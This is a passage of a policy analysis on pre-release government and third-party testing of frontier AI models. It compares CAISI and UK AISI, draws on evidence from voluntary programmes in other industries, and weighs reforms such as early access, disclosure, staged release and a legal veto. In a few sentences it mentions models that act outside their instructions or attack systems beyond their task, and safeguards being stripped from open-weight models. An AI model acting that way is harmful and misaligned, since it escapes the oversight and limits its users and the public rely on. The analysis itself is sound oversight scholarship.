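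### Developers outside the agreements

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release. They can publish a better version, but people who already have the old one can keep using it and remove its safeguards. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, which voluntary testing is least likely to cover.

Meta, Nvidia and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have no announced testing agreement with CAISI. The White House's separate review also leaves out open models, according to people familiar with the discussions cited in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) contrasts Meta and Nvidia with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models the review would cover.

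UK AISI tests open models to see how far capabilities have spread, according to its trends report. It can download them without anyone's permission, but only after they have been released. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that the institute and Peter Haigh of the NCSC both think open-weight models may reach hacking skills comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's in 2027. If they are right, developers with no testing agreement may soon release models as dangerous as the ones governments now review, and those models could not be recalled.

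An agreement might not stop a developer determined to publish, but it would at least give testers a chance to warn the company in time to prevent the harm.

### Money and staff

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which is therefore roughly $80 million. According to The Star, UK AISI had about 100 employees by May, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Farrell (2026) explains in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that UK AISI can offer technical experts double the normal civil-service salary because the government counts the cost as research spending.

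Most of the money in this kind of testing pays for people. At the median prices for each model, all 23 successful Zero Energy runs cost about $7,000, but the institute spent five months building the exercise. Testing agents also takes more work. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that testers can miss a serious mistake unless they examine every step an agent took. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with equipment and overheads (an invented figure), CAISI's budget would pay for 40 of them, with nothing left for building new tests.

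The comparison understates what the US government can do, because CAISI can call on other agencies and the National Security Agency has its own role under the June order. But CAISI's evaluators are the ones who work directly with the companies, and a small team that receives several models in the same month must choose which to test properly.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This fits the defenders' claim that developers value what government testers tell them, but a company that preferred a well-funded adviser to a regulator might make the same request.

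CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. UK AISI has changed leaders too. Its founding director left in 2025, an interim director from the intelligence agency GCHQ took over, and de Zoete was in charge by September 2026. But UK AISI kept growing and publishing through these changes, while the Associated Press describes CAISI as losing staff and falling silent. A company deciding whether to delay a launch might reasonably doubt that the official warning it will still be in the job a month later.

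### What the testers publish

CAISI stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Some findings may have become too sensitive to publish as models got better at hacking, but that would not explain why research on less dangerous subjects stopped too.

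The halt also makes CAISI's warnings easier to ignore, because a company risks less by launching against advice that its customers cannot read.

UK AISI publishes far more and can do so quickly. Farrell reports that it published its results on Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and that the government wrote to business leaders about the threat two days later. On 29 November the institute sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter about the risks of AI, and the government published it the next day (AI Security Institute (2026)). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says Burnham had asked for the letter to be published.

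The letter found "no reliable evidence" that safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". It also warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Warnings about the whole field may persuade governments to act, but customers cannot use them to decide whether a particular model is safe to buy.

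Parliament has found the institute less forthcoming. In July, MPs on the business committee asked to meet the institute's staff for their inquiry into AI and waited almost two months for confirmation. The institute then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, protested to de Zoete (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

Private testing has not filled the gap. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but parts of its report are blacked out. Anthropic refused Byrne's request for the full text because the missing material could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason to keep it from the public. *Racing to the Precipice* likewise finds that a race can become more dangerous when rivals learn about each other's capabilities. Byrne then asked for the material to be shared with a committee that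 promised confidentiality (Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic's reason for refusing is weaker in that case.

### CAISI and the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said policy should come from nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice worried about a broader shift towards treating model safety as a matter of national security and secrecy. He said this would overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

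Others think closer ties could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June give this view some support. CAISI's objections to Anthropic's first fix for Fable 5 mattered because a Commerce Department order was keeping the model offline, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because the White House had asked it to. CAISI is a small technical unit with no powers of its own, so it may need backing from more powerful officials before companies will wait for its results.

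Britain's experience also suggests that technical experts can be close to political leaders and still speak publicly. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025, and Farrell counts the institute's access to the top of government among its strengths. Burnham used that access to get a worrying letter published. But a prime minister who wants a global agreement on AI safety has good reason to publicise such a letter, whereas Trump has dismissed warnings that AI threatens humanity.

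Political pressure could distort American findings in either direction. Officials might tone down a warning about a company they favoured or exaggerate one about a company they were fighting. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Department of War when the government took Fable 5 offline. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI result, but outsiders could not detect a change as long as CAISI publishes nothing.

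## What voluntary programmes did in other industries

Economists have studied voluntary programmes in other industries for decades, with much better data than anyone has on AI releases. Most of their evidence comes from US pollution control, where larger factories must by law report their toxic emissions whether or not they have joined a programme. Companies that joined these programmes promised to behave well, so the programmes resemble the AI agreements more than the AI tests. Restaurant grades and crash-test ratings are closer to a published test result, and drug approval is the best-known case of a regulator that can keep a product off the market.

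### Selection bias

Comparing firms that join a voluntary programme with firms that stay out can be misleading, because the two groups may already differ. This problem is called selection bias. Suppose factories in a voluntary scheme cut their emissions by 30% in five years, while factories outside it cut theirs by 10%. If the members were mostly old, dirty plants whose owners were about to replace the equipment anyway, they would have made the same cuts without the scheme, and the comparison would overstate its effect. Selection bias can also make a programme look less effective than it is, for example if firms join because they find pollution unusually hard to reduce and want help.

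The American chemical industry has a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their research, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report that members' toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for non-members. Once they allowed for differences between the two groups, they found no sign that membership had reduced pollution.

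Studies can allow for such differences by comparing each firm with itself before and after it joined. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between firms, but it uses information only from firms that joined or left, and there may be very few of those.

Another method is to look for something that pushes a firm to join but has no direct effect on the factory under study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, so its Louisiana plant may enter the programme even though nothing has changed in Louisiana. The method assumes that Dow does not use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana. This is slightly awkward because the programme was supposed to spread good practice, but their statistical checks did not reject the assumption.

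### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after the accident at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people and public opinion had turned against the whole industry. The association required all its members to join. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress. A board member of the association described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

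In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members of the voluntary programme, as were companies that polluted more than their peers.

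The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about two. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have made the programme look more effective than it was. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have made less effort because they could cite their membership when criticised.

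The study's main weakness is that members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. Membership had only grown from 130 firms to 160, so they had few changes in membership to study. Their basic models also explained less than 7% of the variation in how fast firms improved. The study is decent evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed it down.

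Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also doubted some of the data. King and Lenox had estimated the size of plants in earlier years partly from the changes in output that plants reported, and a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel roughly four years of reductions.

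The published estimate of a 15.1% increase in pollution intensity deserves some caution. The earlier version used 2,735 plants and found no significant average effect on air pollution per employee, with a 95% interval from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The published estimate is outside that range, so the result evidently depends a lot on the sample and methods. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution by a useful amount.

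The same two economists found much better results for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods are reasonable and both found a benefit, but the estimates differ so much that its size is very uncertain.

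Responsible Care may therefore have reduced accidents while leaving pollution unchanged or making it worse. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. This fits the earlier calculation about AI releases, in which the company's response to a warning depends on its own losses.

### Whether outside checks helped

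King and Lenox thought that a programme like this might need penalties administered by well-informed outsiders. Their model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies run to check one another's safety. Twice, the institute passed its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful and described the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The industry also had few companies, and regulation limited the competition between them.

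*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a later summary of the research from the Tuck School of Business, also lists impartial checks as a feature of effective programmes, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

Responsible Care later tested whether outside checks work without a government regulator behind them. From 2005, members had to get certification from an outside auditor. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant average effect on accidents.

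These studies are a reason to expect little from the external auditors in the White House accord if nothing happens to a company that gets a bad report. However, a statistically insignificant result does not prove that auditors are useless, especially for accidents, which are so rare that a real improvement could be hard to detect.

### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. About 1,300 companies agreed. They did not have to accept a numerical target of their own, and they could leave without penalty. The EPA offered publicity, certificates and a chance to share information about cleaner technology.

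The agency announced that the country had reached the 50% goal a year early. But the agency measured from 1988, which credited the programme with three years of reductions made before it existed. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* points out that other laws were also pushing companies to make reductions, including the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act and an international treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

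In 1999 economists reported that taking part in a voluntary EPA pollution programme had led to significant reductions in emissions. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, disagreed after studying manufacturers in 19 industry groups that had been invited to join. They found that the programme may have attracted some of the worst polluters, but that the fall in emissions from 1991 to 1995 was part of an independent trend. According to Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, the disagreement depends on whether the analysis allows for changes over time that affected every firm. If it does not, a general decline that was already under way when a programme started will look like an effect of the programme.

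A company could join even if most of its factories ignored the programme, so later studies looked at individual factories. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, compared 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined, only some of which had made their own commitment. The facilities that had made one reduced their emissions no more than the others. But the parent companies of the others had also promised cuts, so if that promise led head office to clean up all its plants, this comparison would miss the effect.

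Bi and Khanna (2012) also used records of which facilities had joined, but their comparison group included facilities whose parent companies had stayed out. They found a significant reduction. Their comparison group was less exposed to the programme but probably differed more from the participants, so neither study is clearly better. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) say economists on both sides of this debate argue "with equal conviction".

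Resources also reviewed programmes in Europe and Japan and found effects between zero and 28%, the largest from 33/50. The energy and climate programmes all had effects below 10%, typically about 5%. Denmark's, among the strongest, gave energy-intensive firms a rebate of nearly all of a green tax if they signed an agreement, and made them repay it if they broke the agreement. Even so, the estimated savings were only 2% to 8%. Incentives like this persuaded many more firms to join but had little effect on how much each firm did.

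Weak targets are a common problem. German industry met most of its 1995 climate commitments five years early, but in cement, the only industry with enough historical data for a comparison, fuel efficiency was improving about as fast as it had over the previous two decades. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine earlier studies of voluntary environmental programmes and also found disappointing results. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) quotes Darnall's explanation that some members took the credit without really adhering to the goals, while non-members may have set themselves harder goals.

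One case in the Resources review is more encouraging for defenders of AI testing. Californian utilities advised households on saving energy, and at least two of the three programmes the review examined saved several percent without any financial incentive. Many customers had a vague idea of what to do but acted only when an expert told them. This is measured evidence that authoritative advice can change behaviour by itself, although AI companies differ from households and their engineers already know a great deal about their models.

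### What publishing the result changed

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors were already scoring restaurants, so the reform is a useful test of what publicity adds to an inspection. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and customers became more responsive to differences in hygiene. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, they estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by 20%.

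The finding has not held up well, though it became a standard argument for disclosure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, point out that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit Southern California before the grades were introduced. Hospital admissions then dropped sharply across the region. Using the same method, they found the same "effect" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. They also found that a few outbreaks account for most admissions, so even a sound study over such a short period could miss a large benefit.

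Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the original result in their reply. They still found a pronounced decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but an insignificant one compared with the rest of Southern California. The southern counties are the better comparison because they went through the same outbreak. The grades may still have prevented some illness, but the 20% figure is not reliable.

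Higher scores could also mean that inspectors became more lenient over time. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence of this, along with grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. An AI tester whose results could cost a company a lot of money would face similar pressure to be lenient, particularly if it depended on that company for access to the next model.

The evidence that customers react to published results is stronger. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in San Francisco in which posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. Adding a prominent warning about the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions there by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to need a second.

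Disclosure works less well when the business decides whether to publish. Maricopa County in Arizona made its restaurant grades voluntary in 2011, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to publish. But among those with an A, the better ones published less often, perhaps because they felt they had nothing to prove, so customers could not safely assume that a missing grade meant a poor result. System cards have a similar problem, because the developer chooses which outside findings to include.

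The US road-safety agency has published crash-test results since the late 1970s. It buys the cars itself, so a manufacturer cannot withhold a model or send a specially strengthened one. A poor rating does not take a car off the market. The effect of the ratings on road deaths is hard to isolate because compulsory safety standards changed over the same decades. Still, buyers can compare cars' results before choosing one, whereas the first customers of a new AI model usually cannot make such a comparison between AI models.

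### Deadlines in drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to let a company sell a new drug. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the agency aims to decide most applications by set deadlines.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that drug approvals bunched up in the weeks just before review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were also more likely than others to run into safety problems later, such as a withdrawal from the market or a new warning of serious risks. Reviewers under time pressure may have approved drugs they would otherwise have examined for longer. Alternatively, difficult applications may both take longer to review and involve riskier drugs, in which case the deadlines did not cause the safety problems.

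FDA officials disputed the data in the same journal, and Carpenter and his colleagues issued a correction. The original estimates were also imprecise because withdrawals are rare. The evidence for the bunching is therefore much stronger than the evidence for harm to patients.

The comparison with AI suggests that even a tester with a veto needs enough time. An FDA reviewer who still has doubts at the deadline can decline to approve the drug, though a short deadline might push the FDA to approve it hastily. An AI developer can release its model as soon as the 30 days in the June 2026 order are over, so a short deadline leaves the test unfinished.

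### What carries over to AI

Responsible Care shows that a company can keep a promise about process without improving its results. Its members promised to follow management practices, much as AI companies promise access to their models. The accident studies suggest that voluntary AI testing should work best on flaws that would hurt the developer quickly and visibly, such as those in ChatGPT Agent, and worst on flaws where strangers would bear the loss.

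Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the chemical industry, which should make it easier for a government to know them all and for the companies to watch one another, as nuclear companies do. But AI developers have much more reason than nuclear operators did to fear losing customers to a rival.

The small number also makes the effect of testing much harder to measure. Suppose a government chose 20 models at random to test and left another 20 untested, and that launch delays typically differ from the average by 30 days for unrelated reasons. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 19 days, so a delay as long as the 13 days GPT-5.6 spent in its preview could go undetected. Nobody has chosen models at random, so a real comparison would be even less reliable.

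AI products also change too fast for the methods economists used to study factories. King and Lenox could follow a chemical plant for ten years, but OpenAI replaced its flagship model in under three months. By the time researchers had enough data to judge one testing arrangement, the companies and the government would probably have changed it, as they did several times in 2026.

A more basic obstacle is that nobody has agreed how to measure the harm from AI models. Factories had to report how many pounds they released of more than 200 toxic chemicals, and researchers could weight those amounts by toxicity. The researchers needed these compulsory reports to discover that Responsible Care's members were doing no better than other firms. There is no similar public record of how often people misuse AI models or how much damage the misuse causes. The choice of measure could also reverse the conclusion,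 as it did for Responsible Care. A testing programme might reduce jailbreaks but have no effect on the damage from models that act outside their instructions.

AI models differ most clearly from drugs and cars after release. A drug company cannot alter a pill that a patient has already swallowed, and a car maker has to recall its cars to repair them, but OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent for every user at once. Testing after release is therefore much more useful for a model that runs on the developer's own servers than a late trial is for a drug, although the developer can weaken a safeguard as quickly as it can repair one.

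## Ways to give testing more influence over releases

In the earlier invented example, a company that would lose $0.5 billion by shipping a flawed model launches even after a government alarm. The alarm raises the chance of a flaw, p, to about 30%. Multiplied by the loss, L, that gives an expected loss of about $150 million, which is less than the $300 million cost of delay, C. A reform could make this company wait by lowering C or raising L or p until the expected loss exceeds the cost of delay, or by taking the decision away from the company. At least eight reforms could do one of these things, and most already exist somewhere in partial form.

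### Guaranteed early access

A rule that gave testers the model a fixed number of weeks before launch would lower C, because the company would get the findings while it could still easily change its plans. Suppose each day of delay costs $10 million and a repair takes 30 days. If the testers report on the eve of the launch, the repair delays it by 30 days, which costs the company $300 million. If they get the model 45 days before the planned launch and report after 21, the engineers have 24 days to work before that date, and the launch slips by only six days. The delay then costs $60 million, so the company waits.

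Anthropic says that CAISI and UK AISI have had access to its systems at various stages of development, but that access was voluntary, and the June 2026 order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would create a legal right to access. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and launch plans. The review would last 30 days, and officials could extend it by another 30.

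The main objection to early access is that a company may add filters or retrain the model after testing, so the version tested is not the one released. Testers can partly solve this by measuring the model's capabilities early and checking its safeguards again just before launch. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would also require a new review after substantial modifications. But a jailbreak found in the final week would still be hard to fix, so early access would increase the influence of findings about a model's capabilities more than that of findings about its filters.

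### Publication by a set date

If testers had to publish their results on the day of release, customers would know when a company had ignored a warning, and so would the lawyers of anyone later harmed. That would raise L. Suppose the public warning added $0.6 billion to the company's loss if the flaw caused harm. L would then be $1.1 billion, and the expected loss after an alarm would be about $325 million, so the company would wait.

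No American or British rule sets such a date for government tests of AI. Amodei admitted in September that, in Anthropic's own reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as a concession that a long report can still be incomplete.

Companies can object that a full report would help attackers and rivals. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, suggests in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the developer publish an edited report and file the complete one confidentially with a regulator. The regulator could check for missing material, and an independent party would settle disputes about what to remove. This seems a good answer for technical details, but it is less useful when the main finding is itself dangerous, such as that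 a particular model can break into a particular kind of network.

### A promise to fix findings before release

A company could promise publicly not to launch until it has dealt with whatever the testers find. Breaking the promise would then have a price of its own, B, in lost trust and perhaps legal trouble. The company would wait if

p × L + B > C

B differs from L because the company pays B for launching, even if the flaw never does any harm. If B is $200 million, launching costs the example company about $350 million and waiting costs it $300 million, so it waits.

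Anthropic's old pledge to pause was a promise of this kind, and the assurances that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British MPs come close to one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in late November Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at spotting misuse. The site is a weak source, but if the report is right, Anthropic has again set itself a condition for release and will again decide when it has met that condition.

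A company that makes such a promise can still call a finding resolved, or rewrite the promise when it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did in February. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Karnofsky defends revision by comparing companies' safety commitments to the rough first version of a product, which the maker improves as problems appear. He thinks critics should look at how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions. A promise that nobody could change might commit a company to a bad test for years.

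It is reasonable for companies to revise their thresholds, because these depend on immature science. It is harder to defend revising a commitment after a tester has reported a finding that would trigger it. A company could remain free to improve its commitments but agree that changes apply only to later models. It would also have to specify how serious a finding must be to trigger a commitment, or one minor jailbreak could delay a release.

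### Government contracts and liability

Governments buy a lot of software. If agencies refused to buy any model with unresolved findings, a company that launched against a warning would lose those sales, which would have the same effect as B. OpenAI proposed a version of this in its June 2026 blueprint for federal law. Under that proposal, agencies would ban frontier systems from government devices unless the systems had been through a recognised safety evaluation, and would not buy products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work.

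Khan considers this one of the more enforceable ideas in the blueprint, because the government controls its own purchases and needs no new powers. But she warns that nobody has yet defined a recognised evaluation, and that the rule could end up restricting purchases to a short list of established companies.

Another weakness of OpenAI's wording is that a company would qualify by having its model evaluated, whatever the evaluators found. This gives companies a strong incentive to take the test but none to act on the result.

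Protecting companies from lawsuits just for taking the test could even be counterproductive. The company in the earlier example waits after an alarm because it would lose $2 billion from a flawed launch. If taking the test shielded it from three-quarters of that loss, L would fall to $0.5 billion and it would launch despite the alarm. Protection that depended on fixing the problems found would encourage it to wait, because ignoring an alarm would still expose it to the full $2 billion loss.

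California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would allow state-approved private bodies to certify models. Developers who sought certification would get a defence against some injury claims. How such a law would affect releases depends mostly on what certifiers do when they find a serious problem.

Amodei writes that complying with AI laws should not shield companies from liability, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei takes this position in the second part of his essay on pacing AI, published on 30 November, and Mowshowitz agrees with it. OpenAI's blueprint also rejects "blanket safe harbors". Khan calls that a stance rather than a standard, because OpenAI does not say who could sue, how careful a developer must be, or whether passing an evaluation would count as evidence of care.

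### Staged release tied to results

A staged release lowers C because the company can still sell to some customers while it fixes a flaw. If the example company kept 60% of its sales during the delay, waiting would cost it $120 million, and it would hold back the general release. Its engineers would also learn something about p from the first users.

GPT-5.6's preview and the return of Mythos 5 both happened in stages, but the June order does not require testers' findings to affect how long a stage lasts. Officials and developers could tie the stages to results by agreeing beforehand on what each one requires. For example, a model might go from 20 partners to all vetted security teams once testers had confirmed that a flaw was fixed, and to the public once a specialist team had tried for a set number of hours to break its safeguards and failed.

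Staged release can lead to favouritism, because someone has to choose the first customers, who gain an advantage over their competitors. Published criteria for choosing them would help. Staging also does little about some of the risks that testing may find. For example, a model that attacks systems outside its task can do so just as easily when the user is a trusted customer, such as a bank.

### Evaluators inside the company

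On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit that had earlier investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and model design details, and METR can tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether the removal was justified.

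Most of Anthropic's outside evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Those in the middle tier get less information but can publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

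Evaluators inside a company can change all three terms. They see problems months before launch, when repairs are cheap, and they leave a record that would embarrass the company if it ignored them. They can also investigate an alarm instead of just reporting it. In the example, 95 of 135 alarms are false. If inside evaluators cut the false-alarm rate from 10% of sound models to 2%, an alarm would mean a 68% chance of a flaw, and even the company with $0.5 billion at stake would wait.

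Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize Anthropic in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents, though he still preferred six to none.

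Mowshowitz thinks the labs have stopped short of giving evaluators full employee-like access because they have intellectual property to protect. He writes that OpenAI had announced "at least some form" of embedded evaluators by early December.

Evaluators' independence is another concern. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that this isn't enough because Anthropic and the people qualified to evaluate it come from the same small movement, with shared funders and friendships. Much of the piece is gossip, and it doesn't identify any evaluation that these ties distorted. But the pool of experts is small, and evaluators who hope to work for a lab may hesitate to anger it.

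Amodei says evaluators could come from the government or from private organisations it licenses. Using government employees would also solve two problems with relying on METR, which can inform the public but has no duty to tell CAISI what it finds and no access to classified intelligence about how an enemy might use a model.

### A common waiting period

If every developer had to wait, none would lose customers to a rival by waiting. In the earlier example, this reduced C from $300 million to $100 million, which was enough to make the company delay its release.

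The best-known proposal, from Amodei, is a law that would bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training. He is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. A company could still sell the new model during that period, but testers would be able to study it before it helped build its successor.

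Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety work. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that it also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The reported aim was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. A sceptic quoted by Hot Air suspected that the company had missed its schedule and was using safety as an excuse. Amodei says no safety incident or security breach caused the delay. Outsiders cannot check either explanation without the original plan.

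An American law imposing a wait would not bind Chinese developers. Hot Air cites a November ranking that put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra. Other estimates are larger. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Peter Haigh of the NCSC put open models four to six months behind in hacking. By Haigh's estimate, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a third and three-quarters of the lead.

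That would be a large loss if the Chinese labs kept their pace. Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and stopping rivals from training on American models' answers. These measures might work, but the case for the wait depends on them. A short wait before release, such as two weeks for every covered model, would use up much less of the lead and still remove most of the fear of losing customers to a domestic rival.

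Companies could also agree among themselves to wait before releasing models, but competitors who coordinate their launches risk breaking antitrust law. Lawyers are already writing about this risk, including Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. OpenAI's blueprint asks for legal certainty for cooperation on safety. Khan notes that existing exemptions cover sharing narrow facts about cyber threats, and that companies could use a broader exemption to agree on release norms and keep newcomers out. A waiting period set by law would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

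### A legal power to stop a release

A legal power to delay, restrict or withdraw a model lets officials compare p with the public's loss instead of the company's. Every other reform tries to bring the company's L closer to the public's, but a company can't lose more than it is worth, so publicity and lawsuits can't close the gap when a disaster causes a larger loss. Khan adds that liability after a catastrophe doesn't undo it.

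The export-control order of June 2026 is such a backstop, though the government issued it under a law written for other purposes. That same month, Anthropic proposed a power designed specifically for AI models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would have qualified third parties test models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would let an agency block or withdraw models with unacceptable risks, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft.

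By November, Amodei wanted this power to cover training and internal use as well as release. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his condition that decisions follow a defined process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". After June, his company had good reason to ask for such a process.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that the regulator becomes the single point of failure. Freedom Bunker reports him as saying that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is unfair to Amodei, who did ask for a proper process, but the worry is sound because officials can follow a process and still reach a political decision. Written reasons, short deadlines and a quick appeal to a court would limit the harm from such decisions.

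### Compulsory testing without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint would make testing compulsory but leave release decisions to companies. Once CAISI had enough staff and skill, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before releasing them publicly. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked people or equipment, the developer could launch without penalty.

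The main designs differ mostly in what happens after a bad result:

| Design | Is testing compulsory? | Who tests | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | no | several agencies | the developer decides |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | yes, once CAISI is ready | CAISI | the developer decides but must publish its response |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | yes | qualified third parties | an agency can block or withdraw the model |
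| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | yes | NSA | the developer must generally follow NSA's recommendations |

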